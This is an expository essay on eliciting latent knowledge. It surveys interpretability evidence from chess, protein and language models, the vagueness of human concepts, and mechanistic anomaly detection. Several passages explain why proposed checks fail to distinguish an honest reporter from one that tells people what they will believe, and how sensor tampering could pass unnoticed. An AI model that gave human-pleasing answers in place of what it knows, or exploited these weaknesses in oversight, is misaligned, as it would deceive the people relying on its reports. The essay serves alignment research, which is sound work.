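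One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop later and come out better. Without that weakness, White would have a losing position. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between this puzzle and another one for the same concept is not obvious. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

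So a concept can be new to people, and hard to put into words, without being untranslatable. The study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, because it selected for concepts that can be taught. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many are untranslatable either, because many candidates probably stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, and the filter could also reject a concept if no suitable student was available. Concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations were never candidates.

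For eliciting latent knowledge, unfamiliar concepts in the machine matter less than missing human ones. A predictor could have a thousand of them and still give honest answers about the diamond, as long as "diamond" can be recovered from its internal state. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that human concepts are lost in another chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they report that its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50–65%. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, guessing would score 50%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". The deeper layers may also just drop information no longer needed to choose a move, in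 which case a reporter could read it from the early ones.

### Unmatched features in protein models

Biology has large catalogues of categories defined by people, so researchers can count how many of a model's concepts appear in them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one concept.

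In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the method to a small version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. They compared its features with 433 categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from the protein database Swiss-Prot. In the best layer, 2,548 of roughly 10,000 features matched a category, covering 143 categories in total. When they randomised the model's weights, no features matched, so the matches depend on what the model learned.

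A larger model may contain more human categories. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares versions of ESM-2 with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, using dictionaries of the same size. Features of the larger version matched 233 of 476 categories, while those of the smaller one matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. This is some evidence against the fear that models become more foreign as they improve, at least over this range. *RumiFold* (2026) used a much longer list, with more than 9,000 categories, for a language model trained to fold proteins and for the output of ESM-C, the protein model that feeds into it. Most features still had no match:

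| Source | Model | Features in dictionary | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | About 10,000 per layer | Under 20% across layers; about 24% in the best layer |
| *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 20,480 | At most 13% |
| *RumiFold* | ESM-C | 16,384 | 21.3% |
| *RumiFold* | RumiFold | 16,384 | 13.7% |

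The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different categories and matching rules. For example, one feature in Simon and Zou's study fires on only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It finds 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains but 100% of the domains, so its score depends heavily on which are counted.

An unmatched feature may also stand for something biologists know well. Simon and Zou found a group of features with no Swiss-Prot match and recognised them as detectors for glycosyltransferases, a familiar family of enzymes. Gaps in the database reduce the number of matches *RumiFold* counts, so its percentages are lower bounds.

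Language models can describe features that no database covers. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary for ESM-C in which GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features. A language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so a better test than plausibility is whether the description helps predict how strongly the feature will respond to other proteins. Simon and Zou tested Claude's descriptions of 1,200 features this way.

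We can learn little from these counts about a messy mismatch, because a sparse autoencoder produces a list of separate features whether or not the network uses separate concepts. Whatever does not fit the list ends up in the reconstruction error, which for the *RumiFold* model is 9% of the variation in the activations.

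## When knowledge is spread across the whole computation

Most tools for reading a network, including sparse autoencoders, are used to find a direction, neuron or layer whose activity stands for one thing. A direct translator built on the same idea would be a table listing which of the predictor's variables to look up for each human concept. Such a table could fail even when the predictor has the information needed to answer a question. The answer might depend on a large share of the predictor's variables, or be in a different place for each input. The predictor might also act on a fact without ever computing it as an intermediate result, much as a cyclist steers out of a fall without calculating an angle.

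### Facts without an address

In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center told entrants to expect some single human variables to depend on the same fraction of the predictor's net however large it grows. If the fraction is 1% and the net has 10¹³ nodes, one human variable depends on 10¹¹ of them, and doubling the net doubles that number. Running a translator that reads this many nodes may still be feasible, but nobody could find it by inspecting small pieces of the predictor.

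A model can also represent a fact with only a few activations, but different ones from one input to the next. Suppose the predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language uses a few activations for each entry and adds claims in the order it infers them. "The diamond has left the room" might be entry 12 in one forecast and entry 4,057 in another, where entry 12 is about the lighting, so no fixed set of activations holds the claim about the diamond.

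This defeats the contest entries that let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question, in the hope that the set would contain the fact but too little information about the video to simulate a person. The reporter could instead choose which activations to read for each input, with a penalty for reading more. But the Alignment Research Center points out that on some inputs, determining what a person will believe takes fewer activations than determining what is true, so the penalty favours a dishonest answer on those inputs.

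Other entrants proposed giving the reporter a random selection of activations, since some selections might allow translation but not simulation. Suppose the translator needs 10¹¹ activations, the human simulator needs a million others, and each activation is kept with the same probability. The translator has a reasonable chance of getting everything it needs only if that probability is extremely close to one, and then the simulator nearly always gets everything it needs too. Even at the best probability, only about one selection in 270,000 keeps everything the translator needs and drops something the simulator needs, and the odds are worse for a larger net.

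The list is also a counterexample to a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's activations barely change. The idea came from imagining a thief who puts up a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps answering "stolen". But if the predictor stores sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activations only slightly while reversing the fact. An honest reporter then has to change its answers abruptly, and the human simulator's answers may change more smoothly.

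These are good reasons not to restrict what a reporter can read, but weaker reasons to think that no translator exists. To use a claim about the diamond in its forecast, the predictor has to find that claim in its own list, and a reporter could copy whatever procedure it uses. The difficulty is getting training to produce that reporter.

### The parity of ten activations

A fact can be much harder to find in a code than in a list. Suppose one layer of the predictor has 10,000 activations, each on or off with equal probability, independently of the others. The diamond is safe if an even number of ten particular activations are on, and gone if the number is odd. Whether a number is even or odd is called its parity.

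Someone who reads only nine of the ten activations learns nothing about whether the diamond is safe. If four of the nine are on, the total is either four or five, and the tenth is equally likely to be on or off, so the chance that the diamond is safe is still 50%. The same is true for any other count, any other choice of nine, and any smaller number of activations.

A linear probe doesn't help either. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Since no single activation is correlated with the answer, the usual training methods (least squares and logistic regression) set every weight to zero given enough data, and the probe scores at chance. Someone who already knew the ten activations could choose better weights by hand, such as weights that make the probe guess "gone" whenever five or more of them are on and "safe" otherwise, which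 is right about 62% of the time.

Finding the ten by trial and error is impractical. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten activations from 10,000, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need nearly 10¹⁷ years to try them all.

Anyone who suspects a parity code can take a shortcut. Each labelled example gives an equation in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and the unknowns are whether each activation belongs to the set. A little over 10,000 examples are enough to solve the equations by elimination, which takes roughly 10¹² steps, and an ordinary computer can easily do that. But a few wrong labels can ruin the solution, and the method finds nothing if the code is not a parity. The fact is therefore hard to find mainly for people who don't know what form it takes.

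The usual reply to examples like this is that gradient descent rarely learns such codes. Each of its small steps has to reduce the error, but a network with nine-tenths of a parity code predicts no better than one with none of it, so gradient descent has little to guide it towards the complete code.

Experiments on modular arithmetic show that the process can still succeed when the code is less extreme. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, just as addition modulo 2 gives parity. In division modulo 97, you can tell almost nothing about the answer from only one of the two numbers. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on problems of this kind. It got at least 99% of its training problems right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen problems stayed near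 zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to 99% after about 79,000.

Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". It took a long time here with only two inputs, compared with ten in the parity code. What the network had learned was also visible when Sheppard and colleagues plotted the activity of individual units for every pair of numbers. They saw highly regular patterns, which had been forming gradually long before the accuracy rose.

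Another difficulty for the parity example is that the predictor has to use the fact. If the fact affects the forecast, some later step probably combines the ten activations, and a reporter could read the result there. If no later step depends on their parity, the fact doesn't improve the forecasts, and the example lacks one of the signs Christiano and colleagues use to recognise knowledge. They don't treat these signs as necessary, but without this one it is doubtful that the predictor knows whether the diamond is safe. A network could in principle compute with the coded fact without ever decoding it, as some cryptographic methods do with encrypted data. That possibility is enough for the breaker, but there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a network, since it would need extra computation for no gain in accuracy.

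### Knowledge that is never written down

The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of the Google DeepMind team that studies how networks work internally, questions whether a network has to represent all of its knowledge. The hypothesis is that a long enough list of a network's features, each with a meaning people can understand, would completely describe what the network does.

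The essay takes its main argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A cell in a spreadsheet represents a number explicitly. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it knows it, but no part of the system stands for that knowledge. Dennett argued that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player consults a mental picture of the board to decide where a knight can go. The player then faces the same problem on the mental board. At some point the player has to apply the rule for how knights move without consulting another representation of it.

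For a more concrete case, suppose AlphaZero chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. Some variable records the choice, but the reason for it lies in the search as a whole and may not be stored in any variable. The essay's similar example for goals is a bacterium, which can pursue reproduction very effectively through many separate behaviours without representing that goal anywhere.

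In the vault example, whether the knowledge is tacit may depend on what the owner asks. The system picks a plan by running many forecasts and comparing them, so the answer to "Why this plan?" may be tacit in the same way as AlphaZero's reason. The question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" concerns one event in one forecast. A theft can have many visible consequences, such as a torn screen, a missing van or a later phone call to a dealer. Working out the theft once and reusing the result is an efficient way for a predictor to forecast all of them correctly. Knowledge of rules, reasons and goals therefore seems more likely to be tacit than knowledge of the concrete events in the breaker's examples.

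A reporter can sometimes uncover tacit knowledge by running the system again on different inputs. You can test whether a chess program follows the rule for knights by giving it many positions and seeing what it plays. This works less well in the vault, because each new run forecasts what some sensor will show, and the thief may have fooled that sensor too.

### Where a language model keeps its facts

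Language models can complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores such a fact shows where to change it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 factual sentences that the model already completed correctly.

Causal Tracing locates a fact by first adding noise to the subject of the sentence, which in the Space Needle example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. It then copies the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. ROME changes a fact by altering the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. It normally edits layer 6, because traces averaged across facts point to the early layers. Traces of individual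 facts often pointed elsewhere, for example to layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The traces did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the trace for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried four other versions of the editing task. The traces were most informative in a version designed to resemble tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the traces.

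The work and the model are both old, and the result doesn't show that facts have no location. At every layer tested except the last, ROME moved the probability of the false answer at least 96% of the way to certainty on average, so edit success varied little between those layers and left little for the traces to explain. An edit can also override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. But the result does undermine a common check, in which researchers change a component, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the component held the knowledge. Because the traces of different facts peak in different layers, a reporter that reads only one layer could also miss some facts, which is a mild version of the problem with the list.

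### Adding with rules of thumb, or with clocks

Arithmetic shows in more detail how a network can spread out its computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped in activations from other problems, one component at a time, to see which components affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, did most of the computation for each operation.

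Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain interval. No single rule determines the answer, but their weak effects combine to give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This figure depends on rule types that they defined by looking at the neurons, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a rule to count.

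When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The other rules made up for much of the loss. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to each problem brought accuracy close to zero.

So the model's method of subtraction has no single location, but its answer can be read from one position. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answer from Llama3-8B, and from layer 16 onwards the probes succeeded at the last position in the sentence. A reporter that only has to give the answer can read it there and ignore the thousands of neurons that produced it, which is much easier than explaining how the model subtracts.

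Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same kind of computation. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their analysis, the models represent a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and the pair

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

for each of four periods *T*: 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees more. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The other circles and the straight-line part supply the rest of the answer. In GPT-J, layers 9–14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14–18 form the representation of their sum, and layers 19–27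 turn it into an answer.

To test this, they ran GPT-J on a problem with one number changed, then replaced its activations for that number with a reconstruction of the original ones. The table shows how much this raised the score of the original answer for reconstructions from the nine quantities, for reconstructions from the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and for the original activations themselves.

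| Task | Original activations | Nine main directions | Nine quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The nine quantities do better than the main directions on addition, subtraction and the even-or-odd question, but worse on the other three tasks. For those three, the model probably uses structure that the clock description leaves out.

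The cosine for the circle with period 2 is 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, so it encodes the number's parity along a single direction, where a linear probe can read it. In this case, training produced an explicit representation of the kind of fact that is hidden in the parity example.

The two accounts of arithmetic may be more compatible than they look. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe individual neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers fits both descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but consider them only part of the mechanism. The level at which researchers describe the computation seems to strongly affect how tidy it looks.

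### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce a disorder called a "fractured entangled representation". A concept is fractured if the network handles it through several disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled if changing it also changes things that should be independent.

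Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network draws each picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. One of the pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network of the same design, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures are practically identical.

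Because the input is a position, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing one weight opens the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, symmetry appears only in the final picture, and changing any weight only distorts the skull.

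"The skull is symmetric" is therefore true of both networks' pictures, but only the evolved network uses symmetry as a general rule. A reporter could read the symmetry from that network's early layers. It would have to compare the two halves of the finished picture to find the symmetry in the trained network's skull.

Fracture could also cause a reporter to fail for reasons unrelated to simulating people. Suppose a predictor tracks diamonds through one mechanism in ordinary scenes and another in complicated thefts. Labellers can judge only the ordinary scenes, so a reporter could learn to read the first mechanism perfectly and have no access to the second.

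The Alignment Research Center describes a related problem with training a reporter for each of a series of gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that each reporter needs only a small update from the one before. A predictor might add a new way of modelling the world that has very little influence on its forecasts at first. The reporter then needs a second translation all at once, and simulating a person may be an easier way to cover the new part. The resulting reporter could be honest or dishonest about a fact depending on which part of the predictor detected it.

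It is much less clear that large language models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. The researchers accept that GPT-4 may have learned a single general method, but suggest that it may also just have seen enough examples to hide the fracture. A handful of answers cannot settle which explanation is right, because they differ in what happens inside the model.

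The skull experiment is also open to objections. The disorder might appear because the experiment looked at individual neurons, when the orderly features are combinations of them. Kumar and colleagues examined other combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, and still found disorder. A harder objection is that the network was trained on every point of a single picture, so it had nothing to generalise to, and learning that skulls are symmetric would have helped it little. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether a unified representation appears, but did not try this. Picbreeder's users also chose every ancestor of the evolved skull by eye, which may have favoured networks that vary in ways people find meaningful.

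Sheppard and colleagues cite Cammarata (2026), who suggests that networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers originally thought. Even if that is right, a network could still be fractured, because several neurons could do the same job, each in a different context, and all be easy to understand.

Two of Kumar's co-authors have since tested whether the disorder has practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) first used the function |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetric V. They compared networks trained from scratch with networks built by hand so that a single weight controls the slope of both arms. They repeatedly trained each network towards a different slope and back again, using only points on the right-hand side. The hand-built networks preserved the left-hand side much better, and Picbreeder's networks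 had a similar advantage over trained copies. The advantage depends on new data that fits the symmetry and does not differ too much from what the network already does.

Sheppard and colleagues, who include the same two researchers, tried to make networks more orderly by training a second network to compress the first one's activations and penalising the first when its activations were hard to compress. On a picture of a butterfly, the first network's internal patterns then followed the symmetry of the wings more closely. On division modulo 97, the fastest version reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about one-twelfth as many training steps as the standard method, comparing medians over eight runs.

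If this works for large models, developers could make a predictor easier to read while they train it, rather than accepting whatever structure it learns. Results on butterflies and modular division are far from showing that it will. A pattern can also be regular and easy to compress without matching any human concept, so the reporter would still have to work out what it represents.

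## When human concepts give no definite answer

Some questions have no correct answer for a reporter to find, however well it can read the predictor. Suppose someone has replaced about half of a diamond's atoms over the past year. You could know the position and history of every atom and still not know whether it is the same diamond, because people have never had to decide how many atoms a diamond can lose before it becomes a different one.

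When a concept gives no definite answer about a case, philosophers call the case borderline, and they call a word with borderline cases vague. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes relative borderline cases from absolute ones. If people can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese, he is a borderline case only relative to looking, because his mother can calculate his body mass index or consult a weight chart. No possible inquiry would settle an absolute borderline case, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, similarly says that neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use the word "bald" fixes an exact number of hairs as the cutoff.

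In a relative borderline case, the predictor may have information that people lack, and the reporter should pass it on. In an absolute borderline case, the question has no answer, so the reporter would be making one up if it said "yes" or "no". The two are easy to confuse. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but someone who doesn't know this might think there is no answer to where the tail begins. If the reporter called a question vague whenever people found it hard, it would withhold the knowledge they wanted from it.

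### Four border cases

Christiano and colleagues exclude borderline cases from the builder's game, but they discuss four in an appendix to show what they would want a reporter to do.

In one example, tiny machines have filled Bob's brain. Alice asks him to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because a machine has changed the electrical field in one of his neurons. If Alice asks the reporter why Bob said 7, it may answer "randomness". People have no better explanation for such choices, and they don't understand the detailed chemistry of ordinary neurons either. If Alice instead asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", people do have an explanation: he learned the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. But if a machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer itself, "because he learned it in school" is plainly wrong.

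A predictor that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no variable for a chair that stays the same over time. If someone asks at 7:06 whether this is the chair that was there at 7:05, the reporter should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why it looks practically identical. But if someone has secretly swapped it for a lookalike, it is wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would be just as wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, even though people could disagree, as they do about the ship of Theseus, over whether it is still the same chair.

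In the third case the human theory is false. The predictor represents flu as caused by viruses, while the people asking questions attribute it to miasma, or bad air. The reporter doesn't have to teach them about germs. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such clusters, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, because "miasma" is their word for the real cause of the pattern. If someone poisoned the guests, the reporter should not attribute the illness to miasma, because the cases fit the pattern only by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a mistake about miasma as a counterexample, because the human theory is too poor to support clear statements. They seem right to be cautious, since someone told that miasma was present might drain a swamp and keep sharing cups with the sick.

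The last case is a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues would ask the reporter where the object came from instead of whether it is a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. The built strawberry has no such history. The reporter could say that its atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond human understanding happened, and either answer would show that nobody picked it from a plant.

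### Asking why things look normal

In all four cases, the reporter avoids a dispute about what something is by explaining why it looks the way it does. Christiano and colleagues want to use the same approach for the question they care about most, which is whether people are safe. Suppose the predictor forecasts footage of people living happily. The obvious explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. The reporter has to distinguish this from other histories that would produce the same footage:

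- The footage does not come from the camera.
- The camera is pointing at a moving picture of people.
- The figures are machines that look human.
- The people are real, but they are actors pretending to be happy.
- The original people are there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

Each of these looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it will show people going about their business only if someone designs it to. The reporter only has to avoid giving the normal explanation when that explanation is false, and doesn't have to describe what happened.

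This standard lets some harm through. Christiano and colleagues imagine a marketer who chooses a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. People don't understand how advertisements shape values over so long a period, so the reporter may treat the result as chance. The researchers suggest catching this kind of manipulation by looking at versions of the viewer who saw other advertisements that seemed equally harmless. Almost all of those versions would think the paperclips were a bad idea, which is a reason to doubt the judgment of the version who likes them.

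This comparison can also go wrong. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, then most versions of a person would be mad, and the sane one would look manipulated. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those people have lived in so far, but their method still depends on a good account of what is normal.

### Defining "normal" without the disputed words

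If "the normal reason" simply means "because the diamond really stayed there", the test assumes the answer it is meant to provide. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to avoid this by defining the normal reason through examples:

1. Collect cases where the diamond appears safe and people are confident that nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's own computation, for why it forecasts a diamond in those cases.
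3. For a new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

In a detailed physical model, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, that explanation fails because the arrangement was not stable, even if every atom in the fake is in the right place. A diamond's atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the pattern unchanged. The test can be applied without deciding whether the replica is "the same diamond".

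The trusted cases might include some unnoticed tampering, so the proposal allows for a small share of bad reasons. If people are confident that this share is below, say, 1%, then any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the trusted cases could be the complete set of good reasons. A new plan passes only if every such set accounts for its forecast.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Could a set covering 99% leave it out? | Result for a new plan that works this way |
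|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | No | Passes |
| A locked door stops the thief | 2.6% | No | Passes |
| An ingenious defence stops the thief | 0.3% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | Yes | Flagged |

The test catches the tampering, but it also flags the ingenious defence, and the owner wanted an AI system because it might find defences that people wouldn't think of.

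A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might solve this. When a defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there, just as they do when nobody tries to steal it. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but because of the tampering. The test can therefore trace the causes of the two readings back to where they meet, and accept a new plan if that point is the same as in the trusted cases. The Alignment Research Center considered this approach plausible but set it aside because it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

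In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman describes a version of the test based on features of the activations, such as the product of three activations. Researchers would find features that explain why a model does well on trusted data, then check whether the same features predict its success on a new input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that simpler detectors using a model's internal features separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but not on others. The researchers knew which cases were anomalous because they had trained the odd behaviour into the models.

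The definition by examples avoids most of the circularity. People need the concept of a diamond to choose the trusted cases, but only where nobody disputes how it applies. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a single reason. If a billion slightly different mechanisms each keep a billionth of the diamonds in view, even an allowance of one in a billion makes any one of them look as suspicious as tampering. But if one broad reason covers anything that leaves a diamond-shaped pattern in place, a perfect replica passes. The trusted cases do not determine how finely to divide the reasons, so the definition replaces some of the vagueness of "diamond" with vagueness about what counts as a reason.

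### When a predictor counts as knowing

A reporter is dishonest only if the predictor knows better. Christiano and colleagues list features that together would strongly suggest that it does. Suppose the reporter says that the diamond is there, when in fact it is gone:

- The question is clearly about something in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
- The right and wrong answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by much more than any uncertainty about its value or definition.
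- The diamond's presence has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and answers correctly where people can check.
- Which forecast is best depends on whether the diamond is there.
- Some feature of the computation reliably tracks the diamond, and the forecasts are better as a result.
- In this particular case, that feature makes the forecast fit what happened much better than it would fit a world where the diamond was still there.

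A theft in which a flawless fake replaces the diamond does not fit this list easily. If the camera shows a diamond whether or not the real one is there, the best forecast of the video is the same in both cases. The predictor has to account for the fake to forecast the video, but accounting for the loss of the original may help only if the theft leaves some other trace. Christiano and colleagues don't treat any of these features as necessary, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation. They leave the final decision to human judgement.

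The half-replaced diamond fails at the first item. The predictor may represent exactly how many atoms someone has replaced, but there is no further fact about whether it is still the same diamond.

The same gap appears in the map *c* from the machine's terms to human ones, which Christiano and colleagues could neither specify nor show to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human model both correspond to reality in some way, so translation goes from the predictor's variables to the world, and then from the world to the human variables. The second step has no single result in a borderline case, and a human variable such as miasma doesn't match anything in the world very well. Christiano and colleagues think work can start anyway, because the right translation is clear in plenty of unsolved examples, such as the Game of Life.

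### A diamond replaced one atom at a time

Christiano and colleagues contrast two ways of stealing a diamond. A thief could quickly swap it for a fake and run off with the original, which is a typical example of robbery, or replace its carbon atoms one by one over many years, which is not a typical example.

A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms. Suppose a thief replaces them one at a time and keeps the originals. Replacing one atom surely doesn't turn it into a different diamond. But if that is true at every step, the diamond is still the same one after every atom has been replaced, even though the thief has all the original atoms and could have put them back together at home. Philosophers call this kind of argument, in which every step seems plausible but the conclusion is absurd, a sorites paradox.

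One response, supervaluation, considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose a diamond stops being "the same diamond" once someone has replaced a certain share of its atoms, and the acceptable limits are 10%, 50% and 90%. The reporter answers only if all three limits give the same answer.

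| Atoms replaced | 10% limit | 50% limit | 90% limit | "Is it the same diamond?" | "Does it look the same because nobody has touched it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Same | Same | Same | Yes | No |
| 60% | Different | Different | Same | No definite answer | No |
| 95% | Different | Different | Different | No | No |

When a thief has replaced 5% of the diamond's atoms, the reporter correctly says that the diamond is the same, which doesn't reveal the thief. A correct answer to the question in the last column reveals the thief in every row. At 60%, the reporter can be completely informative by saying "someone has replaced 60% of the atoms", which is true wherever you set the limit for calling it the same diamond.

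The rule has several drawbacks. At 60%, "it is either the same diamond or a different one" is true, because it holds for each limit, but neither half is true by itself. At 95%, "there is one atom whose replacement made it a different diamond" is also true, because there is such an atom for each limit, but it is a different atom each time, so theTML statement isn't true of any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supervaluation also requires giving up some familiar rules of inference. The owner might reason, "If it were the same diamond, the reporter would output yes. It hasn't, so it isn't the same." At 60% this is a mistake, because the reporter wouldn't output no either.

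The rule doesn't remove sharp boundaries either. The reporter says yes just below 10% and declines to answer at 10%, so a single atom can still change its response. Treating 10% as one of several acceptable places to start being unsure requires another range of acceptable limits, and the same question arises about where that range begins and ends. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness.

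The width of the gap also matters in the vault. With these limits, the reporter has no definite answer for 80% of the process, and adding stricter and looser limits would widen the gap. If the owner accepts plans that get no definite answer, the search may find plans that fall into the gap, but rejecting all such plans would also rule out some harmless ones.

Other theories always give an answer, but not necessarily a more useful one. Epistemicists hold that there is an exact limit but that we can't know where it is. If the three limits are equally likely, the diamond at 60% has a one-in-three chance of being the same. The owner could mistake this for a two-in-three chance that a thief has taken it, even though the predictor's output leaves no uncertainty about what happened. Many-valued logic gives sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If "it is the same diamond" is true to degree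 0.4, then "it is not the same" is true to degree 0.6. A conjunction takes the lower of its parts' values, so "it is the same and it is not the same" is true to degree 0.4, the same as "it is the same" alone.

### Several honest answers to one question

A question can have more than one honest answer even when none of its words are vague. The formulas for the two reporters, however, use a function that turns a question and a set of beliefs into a single answer. Christiano's example in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* is "Is there a cat in the room?", answered with "there was until recently, but it probably left just now". "Probably not" would also be honest, and so would "no, but the window is open". To choose among them, you need to know why the person is asking.

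One objection to the whole approach is that there is no single honest answer for a function to return, because answering involves choosing what to mention. A reporter that chooses well needs a detailed model of what people find relevant, which makes it more like the human simulator. The difficulty is greatest for open questions such as "How did the night go?", where the answer depends almost entirely on what the reporter chooses to include.

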